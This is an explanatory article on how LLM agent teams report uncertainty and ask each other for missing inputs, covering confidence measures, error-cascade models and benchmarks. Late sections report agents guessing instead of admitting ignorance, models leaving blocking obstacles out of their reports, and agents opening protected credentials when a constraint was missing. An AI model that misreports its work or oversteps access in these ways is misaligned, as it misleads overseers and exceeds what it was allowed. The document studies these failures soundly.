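# How LLM agents signal uncertainty and ask each other for missing information

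## Agent teams, handoffs and two kinds of gap

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, with instructions and usually with tools such as web search, to carry out a task in several steps. On each pass, the model writes a plan, takes an action and reads the result. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages while working on one task. These messages often leave something out. An agent may be unsure of the result it passes on, or it may never have received a fact it needed. If it doesn't report the problem, the next agent builds on a guess.

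*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from LLM workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand. An agent chooses its next step as it goes, which makes it more flexible and less predictable. Errors can pass from step to step in a fixed workflow too.

Developers build teams mainly because a single model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of Claude models outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, while multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database.

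### Common arrangements

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it. For example, one agent gathers data, another analyses it, and a third writes the report. In the simplest version, messages travel in only one direction, so an agent late in the chain has no easy way to ask the first agent a question.

In another common arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Reid and colleagues point out that the subagents generally do not see the full task. Anthropic's research system uses this design. In the 2025 version, the lead agent started three to five subagents in parallel and waited for all of them to finish. Meanwhile, it could not steer them, and they could not coordinate with one another. Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* (2026) shows looser designs, including a fixed team in which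 every agent has an inbox.

Agents can also hold an open discussion with none of them in charge. Reid and colleagues suggest this for problems such as diagnosing an infrastructure failure, where specialists pool what they find. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists other variants, including a pair in which one agent generates output and the other verifies it.

However a team of agents is arranged, it has handoffs, which are the points where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The upstream agent produces the output, and the downstream agent builds on it.

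### Why agents in one team have different information

The main cause is the context window, the text that a model can read while it produces its next words. Each agent has its own, so the user's original request reaches a subagent only if the orchestrator copies it into the assignment. Designers want this separation. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs the details of one order. A second agent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent can then concentrate on the customer's technical problem, but it cannot tell what the summary omitted.

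Roles, tools and files widen the difference. An agent for customer records and an agent for marketing may each lack access to the other's database. Agents may also keep different histories of the same run. In the system from *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the executor remembers every round, the planner remembers only the rounds whose outcome failed to meet the plan, and the diagnoser remembers only the rounds whose outcome met it. Role can also change how an agent interprets a word. Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut during which a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A public-communications agent takes this to mean that power is back and announces it.

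Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that this asymmetry produces vague or incomplete instructions. For example, the lead agent in Anthropic's research system initially sent short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage", which didn't specify a time period. One subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

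### Answer uncertainty and missing input

Answer uncertainty is an agent's doubt about whether its output is correct. The agent should check the output against another source or attach a confidence signal, which is a number or phrase indicating how likely the output is to be correct. A missing input is a fact, constraint or file that an agent needs but did not receive. In that case, the agent should send a clarification request, which is a question to another agent that can supply the input or settle the ambiguity.

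Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make much the same distinction for agents that talk to people. Their example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. Even a model that has learned every release date cannot tell which one the user wants. They argue that more training cannot remove this problem because it arises when the user asks the question. They cite a finding that such ambiguities affect 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google queries.

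Statistics traditionally divides uncertainty into epistemic (reducible by learning more) and aleatoric (irreducible), but this case doesn't fit neatly into either category. Uncertainty about the missing country is reducible only if the agent can ask before it answers. Whether a team can close such a gap therefore depends partly on whether it has a channel for questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues generally prefer verbal explanations to bare numbers, but they concede that a number works better when the recipient is another automated system, which can apply a threshold to it. That seems right when one agent tells another how uncertain it is about an answer, but a number is not enough when an input is missing, because it does not identify the missing fact. Asking a question is not always necessary either, since an agent that can find the fact in a file may do better to look it up. Lin, Lan and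 colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, accordingly match ambiguity in a request with clarification, and ignorance of a fact with retrieval or with deferring to someone else.

An agent can be confident and still lack information it needs. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt", with no color or size. The agent can pick an arbitrary interpretation, find a shirt that fits it and report high confidence, even though the customer gets the wrong shirt. If it reports low confidence instead, the score doesn't show whether the request was incomplete or the search was difficult. Matsnev therefore asks the agent for two scores. Action confidence estimates whether the chosen action advances the task as the agent understands it. Request uncertainty runs from 0,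 when the request has only one correct interpretation, through 0.5, when the user has probably left a preference unstated, to 1, when critical details are missing.

The same thing can happen to a whole plan. Wang and colleagues describe plans in which every tool call returns a valid response, but the agent never obtains the evidence the task requires. The planner judges the plan feasible based on partial information, and no step produces an error message.

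### The sales-figure example

An invented example shows both kinds of gap. A user wants a forecast of a bicycle maker's 2026 sales in euros, assuming 10% growth from 2025. A planner agent has these instructions, but it asks a researcher for the company's annual sales figure without specifying the year or currency. The researcher has the company's accounts, which give sales of 55 million dollars (50 million euros) for 2024 and 66 million dollars (60 million euros) for 2025. An analyst, which has been told to start from 2025 sales and work in euros, builds the forecast from the researcher's reply.

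| Stage | Gap unreported | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher reads the request | Picks 2024 and dollars | Asks the planner for year and currency |
| Planner responds | No question reaches it | Supplies "2025, euros" from the brief |
| Analyst receives | "55 million" | "60 million euros, 2025" |
| Analyst calculates | 55 × 1.10 | 60 × 1.10 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 60.5 million euros | 66 million euros |

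The forecast of 60.5 million looks reasonable but is about 8% too low. The wrong year lowers it and the wrong currency raises it, so the two mistakes partly cancel. Checking the reply against the accounts would not expose the problem, because the accounts do contain the figure 55 million. Even without a clarifying question, the analyst could have noticed the mismatch if the researcher had labelled the figure "55 million US dollars, 2024".

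Now suppose the planner did specify 2025 and euros, but the accounts are a poor scan on which 60 might be 66. The researcher has every input it needs but is unsure of its answer. Asking the planner wouldn't help, since the planner has never seen the accounts. A second document would help, and so would a confidence signal that warns the analyst.

Simple arithmetic shows how far confidence and usefulness can part. Let the researcher be 95% sure that it copied the figure correctly. Two years and two currencies allow four readings of the original request. If all four are equally likely to be the one the planner meant, the chance that the reply is what the planner needs is 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%. Kirchhof and colleagues give a general formula for an unclear task, which for a finite number of readings becomes

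P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

where x is the request, t a possible reading of it and y an answer. A researcher that reports 95% has assumed one reading and left the probability of that reading out of the figure.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. The model writes "80%" or "fairly sure" beside its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This requires only the model's text and little extra computation, but the estimate changes with the wording of the prompt, and models tend to give high, rounded numbers. Matsnev tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with three prompting methods on five sets of tasks. In every combination, stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training can make stated confidence more accurate.

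Token probabilities give a more direct measure of uncertainty. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a program can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a score. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the word "True". Matsnev notes that most commercial interfaces do not expose the data this requires. Raw scores also tend to be lower for longer answers, because improbability accumulates with each token, and different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability between them.

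Confidence can also be estimated by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often it gives each answer. If eight of ten replies give 60 million euros, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping replies that mean the same and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. Sampling requires access only to the model's text output, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, and an agent that takes many steps would have to repeat the sampling at each step. Actions are also harder to compare than sentences, because two different database queries may return the same result.

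None of these methods reliably detects a missing input when applied to the answer alone. A researcher that always takes the first figure in the accounts will give the same answer ten times out of ten. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe a variant meant to address this weakness. The model writes several clarified versions of the request and answers each one, and disagreement between the answers suggests that the request is ambiguous.

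### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: of the answers that carry 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Testing it takes many answers, because each group of similar figures needs a meaningful success rate. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

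Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower values are better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidence figures are ordered. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose two agents rate their confidence in the same five answers, three of which are correct. The cautious agent's ratings span much of the scale, while the bold agent is nearly certain of all five answers.

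| Answer | Outcome | Cautious agent | Squared difference | Bold agent | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.9409 |
| D | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.0016 |
| E | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| Brier score | | | 0.158 | | 0.369 |

For AUROC, three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs, and the correct answer has the higher figure in all of them except D against C. Both agents put the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. An orchestrator that uses the figures only to decide which answer to check first could use either agent. One that accepts everything above 0.9 would accept both of the bold agent's wrong answers.

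Calibration alone is not enough either. An agent that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since three of the five are correct, but its confidence scores would not help anyone find the errors. Its Brier score would be 0.24 and its AUROC 0.5, with ties counted as half.

All these measures depend on what counts as correct. The researcher's reply of 55 million matches the accounts but is not what the planner needed. An evaluation that checks replies only against the accounts would reward high confidence in the reply that spoiled the forecast.

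Well-calibrated agents also do not automatically make a well-calibrated team. If successive steps are independent, multiplying their confidence figures gives the chance that all of them succeed. At 99% each, ten steps would succeed together about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37%. Lin, Lan and colleagues use a coin toss to show why this can fail when steps depend on each other. Suppose two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25, but the whole run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds. The analyst's forecast likewise depends on the researcher's figure, so the product of their confidences may be far from the chance that the forecast is right.

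## How one unreported gap becomes a wrong result

Small chances of a bad guess add up over a chain of agents. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each has a 10% chance of a gap, meaning it is unsure of its result or lacks an input. An agent that doesn't report the gap has to guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. Each step then goes wrong with probability 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

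Now suppose that the agents report 80% of the gaps and that every report leads to a correct answer. Agents then guess in only 2% of steps and guess wrongly in 1%, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. In general,

P(success) = (1 − g(1 − r)w)ⁿ

where g is the chance of a gap, r the share of gaps that agents report and resolve, w the chance that a guess is wrong, and n the number of steps.

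| Share of gaps reported and resolved | Success per step | Five steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.975 | 88% | 60% |
| 80% | 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

A five-step run contains half a gap on average, so reporting 80% of gaps takes only two questions in every five runs, provided that agents ask only when they need to. Guesses can also be wrong more than half the time. In the sales-figure example, two possible years and two possible currencies gave four equally likely readings of the request, so w would be 0.75 and a chain that reports nothing would succeed only about 68% of the time.

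### What breaks the independence assumption

The calculation assumes that gaps at different steps are independent, that no later agent corrects a wrong guess, and that one wrong guess ruins the final result.

Gaps can share a cause. If all five agents need a currency that the user's request may omit, the gap appears at every step or at none. When the agents all make the same guess, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. When each agent guesses separately, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 90%. Both figures are higher than the 77% for independent gaps, because the wrong guesses are concentrated in fewer runs.

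Agents are less able to catch each other's mistakes when they all lack the same information. Suppose three agents answer the same question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. If all three lack the same fact and make the same guess, the vote is wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single agent.

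*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a factual error in the input that all agents share with the effect of an error in only one agent's input. The researchers gave teams of agents questions that require facts from several documents. They tested six team arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely, with each of three Qwen models. The shared error cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the isolated error cut it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model had the best accuracy without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

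A shared error both reaches more agents and makes their mistakes coincide, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A false fact also differs somewhat from a missing one. Still, the result suggests that a flaw in the original brief does far more damage than a flaw in one subagent's assignment, and that questions about the brief are the most valuable. Extra information can also help when only one agent gets it. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to a single agent, chosen using a model of how errors spread through the team. Accuracy was on average 19 points higher than in teams with no documents, with 16% more tokens used.

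Later agents do sometimes repair mistakes. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three things that can go wrong or right at a handoff. The receiver may adopt the sender's error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Their method for estimating risk therefore gives each handoff two effects on the receiver's log-odds of error (the logarithm of the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right), and averages them:

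effect = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here r is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong, δ₀ is the effect if the sender is right, and δ₁ is the effect if the sender is wrong. A positive δ₁ means the receiver adopts the error, and a negative δ₁ means the receiver corrects it. In four-agent teams of small Qwen3 models, the method raised the AUROC for detecting errors in the final answer by about 0.05 on average over the baseline. It needs the receiver's finished output, so it can flag a bad result for a second run but cannot prevent it.

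If each later agent in the five-step chain had a 30% chance of repairing a wrong input, the silent chain would succeed about 87% of the time instead of 77%. Whether a receiving agent can make such repairs depends on what it can see, as in the example of the unlabelled sales figure.

### How often recorded runs show these failures

The 10% and 50% above are invented. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for failures in real traces, which are complete logs of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The final version of their dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building agent teams), including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents for services such as email and music. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 failure modes into three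 groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result.

Six expert annotators read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five frameworks. They labelled what went wrong in their own terms instead of using a fixed list, then compared and merged the labels until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. This took each annotator more than 20 hours.

Three annotators then tested whether people could apply the list consistently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the first five traces, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators rewrote, split and merged the definitions, and reached 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. Cemri and colleagues report 0.88, the average of those two rounds.

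People could not read every trace at this rate, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them. With worked examples in its prompt, o1 matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the annotators had marked, and about 83% of the failures it marked matched theirs. The taxonomy also worked on two frameworks that were not used to design it, with a kappa of 0.79.

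Three of the modes concern gaps. An agent may proceed on an assumption instead of asking for clarification, withhold information that another agent needs, or ignore what another agent has told it. Their shares of all recorded failures differ greatly between the three versions of the paper:

| | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 151 | more than 200 | 1,642 |
| Frameworks | 5 | 7 | 7 |
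| Failing to ask for clarification | 2.09% | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| Withholding information | 6.02% | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 4.71% | 0.17% | 1.9% |

The October figures are based on by far the most data. Much of the change probably comes from differences in the sample. The March version covered five frameworks running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, while the version Cemri and colleagues published at NeurIPS also includes Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. Each framework has its own typical failures. OpenManus, for example, tends to repeat steps it has already completed, and when it was added to the dataset in April, the share for repeated steps rose from 11.5% to 17.14%. Because the shares add up to 100%, a rise in one failure mode's share lowers the others, even if those failures occur as often as before.

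The combined share of the three modes is steadier than the share of any one of them. Together they make up 12.8% of failures in March, 13.5% in April and about 9.6% in October. This may be because annotators and o1 did not always distinguish between the modes in the same way. Labelling errors could also easily shift a share as small as 0.85%.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard that line is to draw. A supervisor tells a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it uses the email address anyway and gets an error. It then tells the supervisor that the credentials are incorrect and asks for the right ones, without mentioning that the documentation calls for a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what is wrong with the credentials, and after several more attempts the task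 fails. Cemri and colleagues classify this as withholding information, but they note that the supervisor also failed to seek clarification.

A share of failures is therefore weak evidence of cause. Cemri and colleagues warn that different causes can look alike in a trace. If a fact is missing from an agent's answer, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of a long context. One trace can also contain several failures, and an early one may cause the rest. The 6.8% doesn't measure how many tasks needed a question from an agent, or how many a question would have saved.

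Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence of cause. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev's workflow so that it ended only after one agent had confirmed that the program satisfied all reviews. With the same model and requests, the number of working programs rose from 8 to 13 out of 32 tasks (25.0% to 40.6%). The study has no comparable trial that isolates the effect of clarification questions. The models in these traces are also far less capable than those of late 2026, so current teams may have a different mix of failures.

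### How an error spreads when agents exchange messages

MAST counts failures but doesn't describe how one leads to another. In an error cascade, later agents accept one agent's error as true and pass it on. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread much the way epidemiologists model an infection.

Their model follows a single false claim. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t, so that its output either states the claim or depends on it. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability d, perhaps because it checked a source. Each message that contains the claim has a probability b of making its reader adopt it. A reader stays free of the claim only if every such message fails to have this effect, which gives

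sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − d)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Πⱼ(1 − b·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the messages of agent j and 0 if it does not. While the claim is still rare, products of two small probabilities hardly matter, and the equation simplifies to

s(t+1) = ((1 − d)I + bA)s(t)

Here s lists the probabilities for all agents, A is the table of the aᵢⱼ values, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. The outcome depends on the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which measures how strongly the connections multiply a signal from one round to the next. The claim grows at first if b times the spectral radius is greater than d.

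In a mesh of five agents with b = 0.1 and d = 0.3, each agent reads four others, so the spectral radius is 4. The claim spreads because 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 is more than 0.3, and its prevalence is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each round. If each agent starts with a 2% chance of holding the claim, that rises to 2.2% after one round and about 5% after ten. Each message is unlikely to pass the claim on, and agents drop it fairly often, but having four sources is enough to outweigh the corrections. Growth slows as fewer agents remain to adopt the claim, and in the full equation, prevalence levels off at about 22%.

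If the same agents are arranged in a star, where a hub exchanges messages with four workers who cannot read each other's messages, the spectral radius is 2. The factor is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the claim dies out. Halving b in the mesh has the same effect. A note that marks a figure as doubtful could plausibly lower b if readers became less willing to build on the figure, and raise d if they checked it, but the model has no term for a warning.

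A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. Each agent passes the error to only one other, so the error does not multiply. The chain is still not safe, because the threshold describes growth over many rounds, and an error can reach the end of a chain if each agent passes it on just once. In the sales-figure example, two handoffs are enough to put the wrong figure in the forecast.

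Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They planted a random codeword in one agent and counted another agent as infected when its output contained the exact codeword. They then fitted the full equation by searching for the values of b and d that made its predictions closest to the observed spread.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Fitted b | Fitted d | b × spectral radius | Agents reached at the end |
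|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The fitted curves are close to the data, with mean squared errors between 0.0008 and 0.0016 for these three arrangements. But this is weak support for the model, because the researchers fitted two parameters to only four round-to-round changes. The fitted b also ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, so a value measured in a chain would not predict what happens in a mesh. The chain result confirms the threshold's limitation, since the codeword reached 92% of the agents even though b times the spectral radius is zero.

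Another limitation is that the codeword has no meaning, so agents had no reason to doubt or correct it. This may be why the fitted d is almost zero. The experiment shows how easily text spreads through a team, but not how often agents would accept a wrong sales figure that they could check against the accounts.

### Error amplification and team structure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on realistic tasks. The study ran 260 configurations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The study kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same so that differences in the results would reflect the arrangement.

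One arrangement used a single agent, and the others used teams. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator checked and combined the work. In decentralized teams, the agents debated among themselves. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let subagents exchange messages.

People often quote the study as finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures do not compare failure rates. They are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the execution logs and describe as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The task-level factor is the one that compares failure rates:

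task-level factor = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

Kim and colleagues put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply values that are mostly a little lower:

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Task-level factor implied | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
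| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent fails 53.4% of these tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only about 1.9 times as often, not 17.2 times. The 17.2 also can't describe errors spreading from agent to agent, because independent agents never read each other's work, and their mistakes go straight into the combined output.

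The trace-level factor also predicts poorly which teams will succeed. Decentralized teams have a higher factor than centralized ones but succeed slightly more often. In a regression on all 260 configurations, the factor had no significant main effect on performance (p = 0.658), although its interaction with single-agent performance was significant (p = 0.022). Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one value for all six benchmarks, so the factor's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between arrangements.

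The results behind these averages varied widely by task. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately. Independent teams scored 70% lower than a single agent in Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last.

Kim and colleagues also recorded context omissions, a narrower measure that is closer to the problem of missing inputs. In a context omission, an agent fails to use a fact that the run has already established and that its current step requires. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for decentralized teams and 8.3% for centralized teams. They attribute the lower rate in centralized teams to the orchestrator, which combines the subagents' findings. But more channels did not always help. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and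 conflicts over who does what, occurred at rates of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have both an orchestrator and direct links between subagents.

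## Why agents guess or stay silent instead of asking

Agents guess partly because of how developers test single models. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that independently tests AI models, argues that this scoring gives models and the laboratories that train them an incentive to attempt every question.

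### Expected scores for guessing and asking

In the sales-figure example, the researcher had to guess a year and a currency, with about a 25% chance of matching what the planner meant. The table gives the expected score under three scoring rules for that guess and for one with a 60% chance of being right. "I don't know" scores 0 under every rule.

| Points for a correct answer | Points for a wrong answer | Guess with a 25% chance | Guess with a 60% chance |
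|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −3 | −2.00 | −0.60 |

If a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

A guess has an expected score above zero only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 points raises it to 75%.

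Asking improves an agent's score only if somebody answers. Suppose the researcher can ask the planner, the reply raises the researcher's chance of a correct answer to 95%, and the delay takes 0.1 points off its score. Even with no penalty for wrong answers, asking has an expected score of 0.85, against 0.25 for guessing. In a test where nobody replies, a question scores zero, the same as a blank, so a model that learns from such tests practices guessing but not asking.

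The incentive may matter less than this arithmetic suggests. A test score influences a model only if the developer trains on similar scores or uses them to choose between versions. The effect of penalties also depends on how well the model can judge its own chances, and Matsnev found that stated confidence was far above the actual success rate. If a guess has a 25% chance of being right but the agent estimates 80%, the agent would expect to gain 0.2 points even with the 3-point penalty, so it would still answer.

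Guessing isn't always harmful. Artificial Analysis accepts that in some work, such as coding new features, it is useful to attempt things that might fail. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but an agent that receives a sales figure from another agent often has no way to check it.

### Guess rates in current models

Artificial Analysis built its AA-Omniscience test to measure guessing directly. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company says the main score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize refusals. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is in effect a guess rate. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

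Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had nearly halved this rate between two of its models. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Reported in 2026 | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September | 92% |
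| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |

The 59% rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 24% of the whole test. The September figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones. The revision may account for some of the apparent rise from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

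The differences between companies suggest that scoring doesn't fully explain why models guess. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same tests, yet their models' guess rates in October and November range from 4% to 59%. Models can also guess less without giving fewer correct answers, since the improvement in GPT-6 Astra did not reduce its accuracy. But a low guess rate alone is little evidence that a model is useful, because a model that knows very little can achieve one by refusing nearly everything it doesn't know. The lowest rate on the company's list at one point was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

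### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

Fact questions test only whether a model admits ignorance. In a longer task, an agent can also run into an obstacle and finish without mentioning it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two of the company's alignment tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

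Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore report at least some of these obstacles, but fail to when they aren't instructed to. Artificial Analysis found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test for coding agents because it more often left out key facts. OpenAI advertises that both new models use fewer output tokens. This may be part of the reason for the omissions, because caveats are easy to cut from a short answer.

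Such an omission is particularly damaging at a handoff. If a subagent writes a summary without the file it was supposed to use, the summary may look the same to the orchestrator as one based on the file.

### Agents rarely ask about missing constraints

Two 2026 benchmarks, AM-Bench and Ask2Decide, examine whether agents ask for missing information. Both concern questions to people, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents question each other.

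In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context means information such as which data source to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do or open. In a file-counting task, for example, the complete version asked for an exact line count, the ambiguous one asked for a suitable summary, and the one with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce.

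The researchers tested five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu (the maker of GLM) with four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, assembles the text it reads and connects it to tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents finished 77.0% of the complete tasks, and finished 76.5% while also obeying the constraints.

| What is unclear | Runs in which the agent asks | Task completed | Completed within the constraints |
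|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing. A likely reason is that an agent can keep working without a constraint but not without a goal. Agents without the constraints completed as many tasks as agents with the full instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they completed.

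The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design. The evaluator applied rules that were no longer in the request, and an agent cannot ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect. Still, the violations included opening protected profiles and credentials, where a careful agent might have checked first.

Agents often did not ask for information even when they could not finish the task. With GLM-5.3 running in the Codex harness, 112 runs with a missing goal broke no rules but left the task incomplete. The agent asked for information in 55 of these runs and asked nothing in the other 57.

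Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, mainly because so few agents asked. Among the runs in which agents did ask about a missing constraint, the estimated success rate was 64.8%. These estimates assume that the reply supplies everything the agent lacks and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start.

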